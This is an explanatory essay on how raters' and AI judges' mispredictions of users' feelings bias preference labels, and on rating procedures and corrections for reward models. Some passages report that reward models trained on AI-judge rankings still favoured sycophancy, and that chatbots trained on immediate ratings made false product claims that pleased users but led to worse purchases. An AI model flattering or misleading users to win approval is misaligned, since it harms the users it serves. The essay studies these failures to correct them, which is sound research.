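A forecast error would probably change a trained model less than these experiments suggest. Bold text and names are easier for a model to detect than contempt, and in the experiment on bold text no other labels pushed the model in the opposite direction. In a real dataset, many raters will penalise contempt even if they underestimate how much it hurts.

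### Why more raters don't remove a shared error

Suppose accurate raters would choose the blunt reply half the time, but a shared error raises this to 53%. With 100 independent labels, the measured share will typically vary by about 5 points by chance. With 10,000 labels, it will vary by about half a point, but around 53% instead of 50%, because more labels reduce chance variation without reducing the shared error.

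Correlation between raters is a separate problem. Raters who work for the same company, follow the same schedule and read the same upsetting material may give similar answers, so each extra rater adds less information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where the correlation within each group is 0.1. Each group's labels are then worth far fewer independent ones, because the sample size has to be divided by

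$$1 + (200 - 1)\times 0.1 = 20.9,$$

which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. The average shift in the labels, fδ, stays the same whatever the correlation.

With 1,000 independent labels, an auditor's margin of error on a share near 50% is about 3 points either way. With the equivalent of 48 independent labels, it is about 14 points, so a 3-point shift would be almost impossible to detect. The correlation of 0.1 is also illustrative, since nobody has measured it among preference raters.

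Comparing raters with one another doesn't reveal a shared error either. Ferrara and colleagues proved that labels can show how much more one rater favours a feature than another does, if the raters judge enough of the same pairs. But the labels can't show how biased the raters are as a group. If every rater scores condescending replies half a point too high, they produce the same labels as unbiased raters would if those replies really were half a point better. Developers often test a reward model on held-out labels, but if those labels come from the same raters, the test won't detect a shared error that the model has learned.

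### How AI judges can pass the error on

AI judges, the models that now do much of the labelling, may repeat people's mistakes about feelings, because they learned about feelings from what people write and often from their preference labels too. They do avoid some sources of error, since they don't become desensitised over a long shift and have no calm mood of their own to project onto a panicking user. Shapira and colleagues think the bias in human preferences supports using explicit rules or supervision by models instead.

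There is some evidence of this for a different empathy gap. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) gave language models an identity and asked them to predict how strongly someone had felt an emotion. The models predicted stronger feelings when the person shared their assigned race, nationality or religion, much as people extend more empathy to members of their own group. This shows that models' predictions about feelings can depend on things that have little to do with the feelings, though it doesn't show that AI judges underestimate panic.

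Written principles don't necessarily prevent such errors. Gaebler and colleagues had AI judges rank replies using the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The reward they fitted to those rankings still favoured sycophancy. In a separate experiment with gender-biased labels, standard reward models largely reproduced the bias.

A judge's preferences can then pass to the next model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained reward models on GPT-4's preferences and found that optimising harder against them produced replies that GPT-4 preferred more often. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that GPT-4o also rated comparisons used to train Tulu 3, a family of open models. If GPT-4o had learned to prefer unconditional comfort from strained raters, Tulu 3 could have acquired that preference without any contact with those raters. They have not shown that this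 happened, but they propose to test it.

AI judges tend to make the same errors, so using several helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine gave only about as much independent information as two judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges gave about as much independent information as 3.5, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

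Agreement between AI judges and human raters can be just as misleading. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of digital health coaching, compared how well language models and human raters predicted people's behavior in described scenarios. They did about equally well, but both sets of predictions differed from what people actually did. The researchers suspect the main problem is the gap between imagining an action and taking it. If AI judges and human raters agree that the blunt reply would barely hurt, they may both be wrong about the user in the same way.

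## Changing the rating procedure

If human raters and AI judges mispredict feelings in the same way, collecting more of their opinions won't correct the error. A developer can instead change what raters do before they answer. Some changes help raters predict feelings more accurately, and others replace the prediction with what someone actually felt. Researchers have tested most of these changes on football fans, students or shoppers, but nobody seems to have tested any of them on raters predicting how an AI output would make its reader feel.

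### Asking about harm and feelings separately

The easiest change is to ask raters two questions instead of one, so that any later correction affects only the prediction of how the user would feel. For the blunt reply, a rater would say whether it belittles the user and separately predict, on a scale from 0 to 10, how upset the user would be while reading it.

Clearer questions can also make forecasts more accurate, as in Levine and colleagues' exam experiment, but even clear wording can leave some error. In *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* (2010), Meyvis, Ratner and Levav asked people a week before the 2008 US election how happy they would be about the result a week after it. The 73 supporters of John McCain predicted 1.89 on a nine-point scale if Barack Obama won, and later reported 2.73. They overpredicted their unhappiness by 0.84 points, although both questions were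 about the election itself.

A second question takes a rater only a few seconds, but answering one question may influence the answer to the other. A rater who has just called a reply belittling may feel obliged to predict that it will hurt. In one of the studies in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, participants always said whether an unpleasant event had gone as expected before they rated how it had felt, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the first answer affected the second. A developer can measure this influence by randomising the order of the questions. Giving the two questions to different raters avoids the influence, but costs about twice as much.

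### Prompts that widen the rater's view

Other changes try to improve the forecast itself. Wilson and colleagues had half of 88 football fans fill in a diary one or two months before a game between their two universities. These fans estimated how long they would spend on ten activities, such as classes, meals and seeing friends, on a day shortly after the game, and wrote down what they would be doing in each hour of that day. The fans who filled in the diary expected the result to affect their happiness less over the next three days than the other fans did. Both groups made about the same forecasts for the moments right after the game.

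Another experiment compared 27 fans' forecasts with their feelings on the day after their team won. Fans who had not filled in the diary expected to be 1.43 points happier than usual on a nine-point scale, but were 0.14 points less happy than usual. Fans who had filled it in expected to be 0.08 points happier and were 0.54 points less happy. The error was 0.62 points with the diary and 1.57 without it, although with so few people the improvement was only marginally significant.

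The diary seems to work by reminding people that they will soon be thinking about other things. When the researchers asked other fans what had been on their minds two or three days after a game, only 3 of 283 answers mentioned the game. A rater could write out what the panicking user will probably do tomorrow, including the talk, before predicting the user's mood that evening. This might take five minutes, but one diary could be used for a batch of similar prompts.

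Later results are less encouraging. *Testing The Efficacy Of A Defocusing Intervention To Improve Affective Forecasting Accuracy* (Sobel Misieczko, 2025) found no improvement in accuracy from such an exercise before the 2024 US election. *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) reports that similar exercises have had little effect on forecasts about illness, but that exercises drawing attention to how people adapt have reduced the error.

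In an exercise on adaptation, raters could recall a few upsetting remarks and how long each one hurt. The exercise should ask for several ordinary occasions, because people tend to recall unusual ones. Even then, the memories may be too mild, as they were for the ball-game players who recalled their exclusion a week later.

Both kinds of exercise would lower predicted distress. That helps if raters overpredict how long a user will stay upset, but makes their predictions less accurate if they already underpredict it. The diary could also mislead raters about users with little to distract them. Someone who writes to a companion chatbot at three in the morning, for example, may not have classes, dinners or friends to fill the next day.

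### Showing raters their past errors

People often don't notice that their forecasts were wrong, which makes it harder to learn from them, even over years. Three days before a Super Bowl, Meyvis and colleagues asked students how happy they would be in general five days after the game if their team lost. The 19 fans of the losing team who cared about the game had predicted an average of 3.95 on a seven-point scale but reported 4.89. They later recalled predicting an average of 4.47, which made the error seem less than half its actual size. The McCain supporters also remembered their forecasts as milder than they had been.

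In a later experiment with sweets, reminding people of their actual forecasts helped them adjust their next ones. A developer should therefore save each rater's forecasts and show them beside the feelings that recipients reported. For example, a rater might see that they predicted distress of 4 for the blunt reply and that its recipients reported 6 on average. An average is better than one person's report because a single recipient may have reacted unusually.

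Ricardo's *Learning from Experience* provides some evidence that people can quickly learn to predict their feelings more accurately. She gave 208 undergraduates invented scores on a word puzzle, so that some believed they had beaten 97% of their peers and others only 26%. The students had predicted stronger feelings than they reported, and they moved their predictions for a second puzzle towards what they had felt. After a bad score, the new predictions no longer differed reliably from those feelings, but after a good score they were still too high.

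These students made the same prediction twice within one session, so what they learned may not carry over to a different situation. Meyvis and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found that their enjoyment of a jellybean didn't depend on the flavour they had eaten before it. They remembered this correctly but still expected order to matter for ice cream and songs. Raters who learn to predict reactions to insults may likewise get no better at predicting reactions to bad medical news.

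Ricardo's students with more symptoms of anxiety or depression also updated their predictions less accurately, though the correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.16). If the same is true of strained raters, feedback would work least well on the raters a developer may most need to correct. The main added work for the developer would be maintaining a validation sample and refreshing it, because raters will eventually recognise the old replies. Researchers also can't ethically test the most hurtful replies on volunteers, so raters would get their feedback on mild ones. They might then apply the same correction to severe replies, where it could be wrong.

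### Relying on people who have received the reply

A developer can also ask people who have already experienced the event. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes two experiments that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues published in 2009. In one, female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some first saw the man's profile and photograph, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's errors were about half as large.

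The other experiment more closely resembles receiving a hurtful reply. Eighty-eight students wrote a story, believing that someone would use it to assign them to one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of the types before predicting how they would feel about each result. The other half learned only how another student had felt after being assigned to the least flattering type. All the students were then assigned to that type, which describes people whose relationships supposedly end because their partner finds someone more suitable. Students who had relied on another person's reaction predicted their own with 63% less error.

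A rater who reads an insult and imagines its effect is in much the same position as the students who read the descriptions. But those students were predicting their own reactions, and the other student came from a similar background. A reaction from a user who was merely curious about public speaking would be less useful for predicting how someone panicking the night before a talk would feel.

The method works better when people react similarly. Gilbert and his colleagues, quoted in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009), explain that another person's report predicts a reaction better than imagination does when people's reactions vary little and imagination is badly wrong, and worse when the opposite is true. *Pleasure by Proxy* (Harvard Magazine, 2010) gives "What's your favorite number?" as a question on which a stranger's answer would be little help.

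Averaging reports reduces the problem. If recipients' distress has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent reports typically misses the true average by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

When reports have a standard deviation of 2 points, a single report is typically off by 2 points, the average of four by 1 point and the average of sixteen by half a point. Forecasts that are always 1 point too low are therefore more accurate than a single report, about as accurate as the average of four and less accurate than the average of sixteen.

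However, showing these averages to raters may not help much, because people discount them. In one of Walsh and Ayton's experiments, 591 people imagined developing kidney disease and predicted how happy they would be after a year. One group learned only that ten kidney patients had reported an average happiness of 6.5 out of 9, a second read a description of the disease and its treatment, and a third got both.

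People who had only the patients' average made predictions closest to it, and those who had only the description made the least accurate ones. Adding the description to the average pulled predictions away from 6.5. Even with no description, people expected to be less happy than the patients. (Nobody in the experiment developed the disease, so Walsh and Ayton used the patients' average as their best estimate of how the participants would have felt.)

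In further experiments with an invented illness, Walsh and Ayton raised the number of patients included in the average from 10 to 1,000, and people discounted the average just as much. Raters always have the equivalent of the description because they have to read the reply. They may therefore treat sixteen recipients' reports as one more opinion to weigh against their own.

Using the recipients' average directly as the feeling label would be simpler. For a reply that nobody has received, raters could choose the most similar reply from the tested set, and the developer could use that reply's average. Raters would then judge similarity between replies instead of predicting feelings. Nobody seems to have tested how well this works, and it would fail if raters matched replies on wording and missed the part that hurts.

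Stories can also pass on experience, but the developer has to choose them according to whether raters overpredict or underpredict their feelings. Shaffer, Focella and colleagues (2015), in *Experience Narratives Targeting the Direction of Bias Reduce Affective Forecasting Errors*, had students predict the discomfort of ten medical events, such as giving blood, and the students overpredicted it for eight. Reading four people's accounts, which the researchers had chosen to counter the expected error, reduced the overprediction for five of those eight.

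In a second experiment, 150 students predicted how uncomfortable it would be to keep a hand in ice water, and those who read no stories underestimated the discomfort. Reading two stories about how painful it was eliminated the error. Reading two stories that described it as painless didn't, but people who read them reported less discomfort when they did the task. Harrowing accounts from users could therefore correct raters who underpredict distress and mislead those who overpredict it. People in a validation sample who will receive the replies shouldn't read such accounts beforehand, because the accounts could change what they feel.

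### Raters who have been in the user's situation

When there are no reports from recipients, a developer can recruit raters who have been in the user's situation. Outsiders can misjudge what matters to the people concerned. Coleman cites a study in which charity donors guessed how much homeless people valued different needs. On a 10-point scale, the donors guessed 6.81 for psychological needs, such as meaning and purpose, and 8.84 for physical needs, such as food, but homeless people rated both at about 8.5. Those ratings measured importance, so they don't show how far outsiders would misjudge distress.

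Raters should have recent experience of the situation, because people forget how much rejection hurt. They shouldn't have too much of it, because that makes it harder to imagine a newcomer's reaction. For the blunt reply, someone who gave a dreaded talk last week may be a better rater than someone who dreaded talks ten years ago or a coach who hears about them every day. Finding such people for every topic is expensive. They may also assume that everyone reacts as they did, so the developer would still need several raters for each reply.

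### Rating inside a live conversation

A rater who has a talk tomorrow could also ask the chatbot for help with it and rate each reply as it arrives. The rater is then a user and doesn't have to predict the immediate reaction. PRISM's participants rated live conversations this way, though mostly not while in distress.

Live conversations can feel quite different from what people expect. In *The Zoom solution*, people predicted how a conversation with someone who held opposing views would go, then had one. They found it less stressful (by 1.11 standard deviations) and more enjoyable (by 1.28) than they had predicted, and they spent less time in conflict than they had expected. But these conversations were between people, and participants made their predictions before the conversation started. A developer would need to know how live ratings compare with ratings by someone who reads the transcript.

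Comparing two replies is harder in a live chat. If the contemptuous reply and the kind one appear side by side, the rater sees that contempt was only one of two possible answers, which may make it hurt less. If each rater sees only one reply, the comparison is between people, and differences in how they use the scale no longer cancel out. A compromise is to give each rater both kinds of reply, in random order, in two similar chats a week apart. This takes far longer than reading two transcripts, and the second chat can't exactly repeat the first.

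Live rating also can't safely cover the most vulnerable users. Because it records how people feel at the time, it will favour flattery and confident false answers unless the developer checks for them separately.

### Rating after the consequences are known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose training models on hindsight ratings, which raters give after seeing the real or simulated consequences of an output. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess its consequences, and that the advice itself can distort the guess. Training on immediate ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for making people too optimistic.

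Most of the experiments involved shopping. A customer who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution considers three products. The chatbot can see all the features, but the customer has to ask about them. After the chat, the customer buys a product or leaves. The customer then learns from a simulation whether the product met the requirement, and only after that says which of two shops' chatbots gave better service.

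The researchers tried two versions. With partial hindsight, the evaluator gets limited information about the outcome, as a real buyer might. With oracle hindsight, the evaluator gets complete information. In both versions, the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve its score by making false ones.

The training labels came from Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, rather than from human raters. It played the customer, simulated the outcomes and made the comparisons. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three tasks (shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing online courses) and used them to train smaller Llama models. As training on immediate ratings continued, the simulated customers became more satisfied with the advice but made worse purchases. In one example, advice from a model trained this way listed two televisions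 as having 8K resolution when neither did, whereas advice from a model trained on hindsight ratings listed none of the three as having it.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained models on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per scenario talking to each model. Participants rated their satisfaction right after making a decision. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

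The researchers also calculated each participant's true utility. It was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,250 for a suitable television when the cheapest one cost $1,000 would score 0.8.

| Result | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
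|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return products | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have thought the two models about equally good. Those ratings correlated reliably with true utility for the model trained on hindsight ratings, but not for the model trained on immediate ratings.

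Training on hindsight ratings also helped outside shopping. On one set of tests for made-up information, the average score was 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.44 before either.

The human study tested the finished models, so it doesn't show that human raters would produce equally good training data. To check the AI evaluator, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the AI in all ten, but with so few scenarios, that would happen about 5% of the time even if the true rate of agreement were 74%. Still, human hindsight ratings seem to contain useful information, since participants' satisfaction with the standard model dropped by more than a point once they knew the outcome.

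How long to wait before asking for a rating depends on how long the consequences last. Liang and colleagues show that if the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the later steps can change the comparison between two models by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and the bracket is the range of possible rewards in a single step. If a step is a day, γ is 0.9 and the range is 1 point, the limit is about 4.3 points after a week and 0.13 after 40 days. These are worst cases, and if an insult stops mattering after two days, a later rating would add almost nothing.

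### Why simulated hindsight may not work for feelings

Liang and colleagues tested advice about purchases, restaurants and courses, not emotional harm. Their method works because the facts it relies on, such as a television's resolution, are fixed whatever the chatbot says. The distress a reply causes depends on exactly what the chatbot said, so a simulator would have to predict the user's reaction from the reply. That replaces the rater's affective forecast with a model's, and the model may have learned the same mistakes from people. A chatbot could also learn to write replies that the simulator wrongly rates as harmless.

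If the simulation shows the user laughing off the contempt and giving a good talk, the rater will probably judge the reply less harshly, but will have learned nothing about how a real user would react. A vivid account might make the rater more confident in a wrong judgment.

The method could still help where a comforting reply makes a factual claim. If a chatbot tells a worried user that a mole is harmless, a simulation can reveal a diagnosis that doesn't depend on the reply. The rater can then judge the reply knowing whether the reassurance was true. Simulations should include harmless diagnoses as often as they occur in reality, or raters will learn to prefer alarming replies.

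When rating how a reply makes users feel, it is safer to rely on real consequences than simulated ones. A developer can ask users a week later how they feel about the reply, or show raters what users reported. But memory distorts these reports too. Coleman writes that people judge a past experience mostly by its worst moment and its end, with little regard for how long it lasted. Colonoscopy patients, for instance, didn't remember longer procedures as more painful. A user who was upset for an hour may therefore give the same rating a week later as one who was upset for a day.

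Raters who know how things turned out can also judge a reply unfairly. If a user's presentation went badly because the projector broke, a rater may blame the chatbot's advice. The developer should show raters the outcomes for several users who received similar replies, and keep the reports that users gave at the time.

### Breaks, rotation and exposure limits

Changing the questions may do little if the raters are exhausted. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that psychological support, fair pay and limits on distressing material may make preference data more reliable as well as protecting raters. They haven't tested this, and no experiment seems to show how many distressing prompts a rater can read before their forecasts get worse.

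A developer can test whether raters' schedules affect their predictions by assigning the schedules at random. One group might read forty distressing prompts in a row, while another reads the same prompts mixed with ordinary ones and takes regular breaks. Both groups would then predict recipients' feelings for the same validation sample. The developer should also record the share of sensitive prompts in each rater's recent work, the length of each session and the gaps between judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest these as substitutes when nobody has measured raters' exposure directly.

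When raters rotate from content moderation to preference work, the strain may carry over, even if the change looks like a rest. A rater who spent the morning on violent videos may need ordinary work in the afternoon rather than messages from grieving users. Exposure limits also require recruiting and training more people to produce the same number of labels.

Rest may reduce desensitisation and strain, but it won't close the empathy gap between a calm rater and a frightened user. Breaks are meant to keep rating work from adding another error, and they protect raters even if their labels don't change.

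### Putting raters into a hot state

If calm raters underestimate distress, a developer might consider upsetting them before they rate. The exclusion experiments suggest that this can raise estimates of social pain, but only if the induced feeling matches the one being estimated. A developer would need separate procedures for humiliation, grief and fear, and would have to repeat them as the feelings wore off.

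The main objection is that this harms raters and could bring back a trauma for some of them. It could also replace underprediction with overprediction, and the developer would have to measure users' feelings to find out. With those measurements, the developer would have much less reason to upset raters.

Loran Nordgren, who led the exclusion experiments, told Kellogg Insight that inducing social pain isn't the answer, but that knowing about the bias helps. His five experiments didn't test whether knowing about it helps. A warning that people underrate the pain of snubs would be easy to add, but it could raise forecasts that were already accurate or too high. The warning should cover only the kind of reply and the time period for which the developer has found that raters underpredict.

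A better way to get raters in a hot state is to recruit people who are already nervous for an ordinary reason, such as having to give a talk the next day. They should know what the work involves and be free to refuse it. Even with these safeguards, it would be wrong to recruit people in crisis, because getting them help matters more than collecting data.

### A procedure for rating replies to distressed users

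For replies to people anxious about ordinary events such as talks, exams and job interviews, a developer could combine these changes as follows.

1. Send conversations with signs of crisis to trained specialists, who judge the replies against clinical and safety rules. Don't use volunteers' feelings to relax those rules.
2. Recruit raters who have recently faced a similar event, mix distressing prompts with ordinary ones, and let raters skip any prompt without losing pay.
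3. Ask whether each reply belittles the user, and separately how upset the user would be while reading it. Randomise the order of the questions, and have the same rater answer both for both replies in a pair.
4. Choose about 20 replies that are mild enough to test, and give each one to at least 16 consenting people in live chats about their own events. Ask how upset they are immediately, then ask again a week later how they feel about the reply.
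5. After raters have made their forecasts for half of these replies, show them what the recipients reported. Keep the other half hidden to check whether the feedback improves later forecasts.
6. For labels about the next day's mood, use recipients' reports where they exist. Try the diary exercise only if forecasts turn out too high.
7. If a reply makes a factual promise, let raters see a simulated outcome before they judge the advice, but not before they predict the user's distress.

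With 20 replies and 16 recipients for each, step 4 takes 320 chats. That is enough for a useful average for each reply if people's reactions have a standard deviation of about 2 points, but not enough to detect a small forecast error across all such replies. A developer who can't run that many chats should still separate the questions and look after the raters, but leave out the diary, the stories and the warnings, because without recipients' reports nobody can tell whether those would move the forecasts in the right direction.

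## Correcting the labels and the reward model

A developer who already has a large set of labels usually can't have raters redo them. The alternatives are to undo the error with a formula, recalculate the forecasts from a validation sample, or give less weight to labels that look mistaken. Any of these can make the labels worse, and nobody can tell from the labels alone when that has happened.

### Undoing an assumed bias

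In Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, Shah and colleagues mention correcting raters' biases by "inverting" a model of human behaviour. This means working back from what a biased person said to what they would have said without the bias. Solving the projection-bias formula for the future feeling gives

$$\text{feeling in the future state} = \frac{\text{predicted feeling} - \alpha\times\text{feeling in the present state}}{1-\alpha}.$$

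Suppose a rater would put their distress at the blunt reply at 1 out of 10 today, and forecasts 4 for the night before a talk. With an α of 0.4, the corrected forecast is (4 − 0.4)/0.6 = 6. If people do feel 6 that night, the correction removes the whole error.

The formula raises every forecast that is higher than the rater's present feeling, even when the forecast is already right or too high.

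| What people feel | Forecast error before the correction | Forecast error after it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | +1 | +3 |

In the last row the rater overpredicted, as research on the impact bias would suggest, and the correction tripled the error.

The result also depends heavily on α. The same forecast becomes 4.75 with an α of 0.2, 8.5 with an α of 0.6, and 11, which isn't on the scale, with an α of 0.7. The correction also magnifies random differences between raters. With an α of 0.4, two forecasts that were 1 point apart end up 1.67 points apart.

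*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows how much can depend on the assumed bias. The researchers simulated people moving around a grid in search of rewards, then tried to infer the rewards from the moves. They scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would collect using the method's guesses. A method that assumed perfect planning scored 98.1% when the simulated person did plan perfectly, but 8.7% when the person's choices were also partly random.

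They also give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early but misses the deadline because it takes much longer than the two weeks the student expected. Software that attributed the delay to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

When the bias is known, though, it can be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from their path. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can learn which one that is.

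A developer would have to measure its own raters' bias in a validation sample. It could then estimate the correction directly from that sample, without assuming a formula.

### Calibrating on a validation sample

Calibration means finding the line that best predicts recipients' reports from raters' forecasts in the validation sample. Suppose that for insults the line is

$$\text{experienced feeling} = 1.0 + 0.6\times\text{forecast}.$$

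A forecast of 6 then becomes 4.6, and a forecast of 2 becomes 2.2. Unlike inversion, this correction can lower some forecasts and raise others, depending on what recipients reported.

Each type of harm needs its own fitted line. If raters underpredict the distress from insults by 1 point and overpredict the distress from graphic descriptions by 1 point, a single line fitted to equal numbers of both could show no average error and leave both errors uncorrected. Distress while reading and mood the next day need separate lines for the same reason.

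A slope below 1 doesn't prove that raters are biased. Suppose the true distress varies between replies with a standard deviation of 1.5, and raters' forecasts are right on average but scatter around the truth by the same amount. A very high forecast is then probably high partly by chance, and the best slope for a single rater's forecast is

$$\frac{1.5^2}{1.5^2+1.5^2} = 0.5.$$

The average of nine independent forecasts scatters by only 0.5, so the best slope rises to 0.9. The developer should fit the line using the same number of forecasts per output as the main dataset has, because a line fitted to averages of nine would correct single forecasts far too little.

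### Returning the corrected forecasts to the comparison

Suppose a blunt reply scores 8 for helpfulness and raters forecast distress of 6, while a gentler reply scores 5 and raters forecast distress of 2. If each point of distress cancels a point of helpfulness, the net scores are 2 for the blunt reply and 3 for the gentle one. Calibration changes the distress values to 4.6 and 2.2, so the net scores become 3.4 and 2.8, and the blunt reply ranks higher. The 1.0 in the equation doesn't affect this ranking because it is subtracted from both scores. It wouldn't cancel out if one reply were insulting and the other graphic, because they would have different calibration equations.

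How many points of helpfulness a point of distress should cost is a decision about values, and calibration can't settle it.

The developer can turn the corrected scores into a new label for the pair. If the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.6 for the blunt reply means that accurate raters would choose it about 65% of the time. The developer can train the reward model on that percentage instead of a single choice.

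Many datasets contain only choices, without helpfulness scores. For these, the developer can collect forecasts for the same replies and put the known error into the training loss:

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} + b).$$

Here b is the part of the chosen reply's lead that comes from the error. Raters forecast a 4-point gap in distress, but the calibrated gap is 2.4, so they penalised the blunt reply by 1.6 points too much. This makes b +1.6 if the rater chose the gentle reply and −1.6 if the rater chose the blunt one. When the reward model scores the replies equally, the strength of the update is 0.17 for a gentle choice and 0.83 for a blunt one, instead of 0.5 for both, so the model learns more from a choice made in spite of the error. These values assume that raters subtracted a full point for each point of forecast distress. If they subtracted half a point, b should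 be half as large.

Ferrara and colleagues use a loss of this form, but estimate b during training. In their simulation of raters who favoured certain names, this removed 81–95% of the shift that ordinary training caused. By default, however, the method keeps a feature as common as it was in the original model, so a model that was already too curt would stay that way. They suggest that a small set of judgments from raters known to be unbiased could instead determine how common the feature should be. For feelings, recipients' reports could serve this purpose.

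### How far the calibration can be trusted

A validation sample gives only an estimate of the slope. Suppose it has 20 outputs, the forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 1.5, and recipients' averages typically fall 1 point from the line. The standard error of the slope is about

$$\frac{1}{1.5\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.15,$$

so a slope of 0.6 could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. In the example above, the blunt reply's lead is 3 minus 4 times the slope. It wins by 1.8 points at one end of that range and loses by 0.6 at the other. With 100 outputs, the range narrows to roughly 0.47–0.73, and the blunt reply stays ahead throughout.

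Collecting more preference labels doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the slope, because every corrected label of that type uses the same slope. The developer can train one reward model on labels corrected with a low slope and another on labels corrected with a high one. If the language models trained with them behave differently, the validation sample is too small to estimate the slope precisely enough.

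The line may also fail for outputs unlike those in the sample. Shah and colleagues had to assume that their simulated people made the same kind of mistake in similar situations, and called this a strong assumption because people probably have different biases in different tasks. For ethical reasons, a validation sample has to leave out the cruellest replies, whose effects raters may misjudge most. Suppose raters correctly forecast that recipients of a cruel reply would feel 9. The line for mild insults would lower that forecast to 6.4. A developer should apply the line only to the kinds and strengths of reply that the sample contains.

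The people can differ as well as the replies. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), which treats preference labels as a problem of cause and effect, notes that earlier work hadn't dealt with confounding by user characteristics. Someone who asks a chatbot for help at three in the morning may differ from a volunteer with the same question in ways that change how an insult feels. Raters' condition matters too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a set of labels as an average over raters' states, so a line fitted to labels from rested raters may not suit labels from the end of a long shift.

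A model trained on the corrected reward will tend to produce replies that raters think are harmless, and some of these, perhaps politely worded condescension, will hurt people. The old model may have produced few such replies, so a validation sample drawn from its outputs would hardly contain them. The validation sample therefore needs some fresh outputs from each new model.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

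Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, leave raters' choices as they are but reduce the influence of the suspicious ones. They write the Bradley-Terry model with an extra number, β:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(\beta(r_i - r_j)).$$

With a high β, raters nearly always choose the reply with the higher reward. With a β of 0, they might as well toss a coin. Developers usually use one value for every label, but Horter and colleagues calculate one for each:

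$$\beta = \sigma(k(\theta - D)).$$

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, θ is the threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls as D passes θ. For the larger dataset, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β falls steeply near the threshold, from about 0.9 when D is 0.33 to about 0.2 when D is 0.45.

D has to depend on which answer the rater chose. One of their examples is a well-known question about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose 75 of 100 raters make this mistake. If their choices have a weight of 0.2 and the other 25 have a weight of 0.9, the mistaken choices count for 15 and the correct ones for 22.5, so the correct answer wins. If all 100 labels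 had the same weight because the question is a tricky one, the result would still be 75 to 25. (Since β is inside the logistic function, it isn't exactly a vote count, but fitting the reward model to these labels also puts the correct answer ahead.)

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke such mistakes. The first, BRU, has 205 questions covering eight biases, and the second, CogBias, has about 29,000 test cases covering 29. The researchers turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and the one a biased person would give, then simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on the resulting labels and used it to train a language model.

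On CogBias, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training, about 1.8% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the method. On BRU, the method scored 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for a fixed β, though the test had only 21 questions. In a separate BRU comparison, a version that judged only whether the question was tricky scored 9.4%, and one that judged only the chosen answer scored 54.6%.

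These are large gains, but the method depended on knowing the correct answers. The researchers used them to choose k and θ. They also checked the CogBias detector on 20 labelled examples of each bias, and reversed its scores for biases where it tended to pick out the wrong answer. Even then, the benefit depended on how accurate the detector was. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where the detector was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time.

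Suppose 75 of 100 raters choose a gentle reply over a blunt one. A label-error detector built on the assumption that raters exaggerate distress might count each gentle choice as 0.2 votes and each blunt choice as 0.9, so the blunt reply would win by 22.5 to 15. A detector built on the assumption that raters underestimate distress would swap those weights, and the gentle reply would win by 67.5 to 5. Only evidence about what recipients felt can show which assumption is right. A language model can't supply that evidence from general knowledge, because it may have learned people's mistaken forecasts.

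The method also works best when some raters avoid the mistake. When the simulated raters chose the biased answer five times out of six, accuracy on CogBias fell to 53.5%. A calm rater's forecast error may affect every label, which would leave no unaffected labels to weight more heavily. Calibration suits such an error better because it adjusts the size of each forecast and doesn't require any of them to be right.

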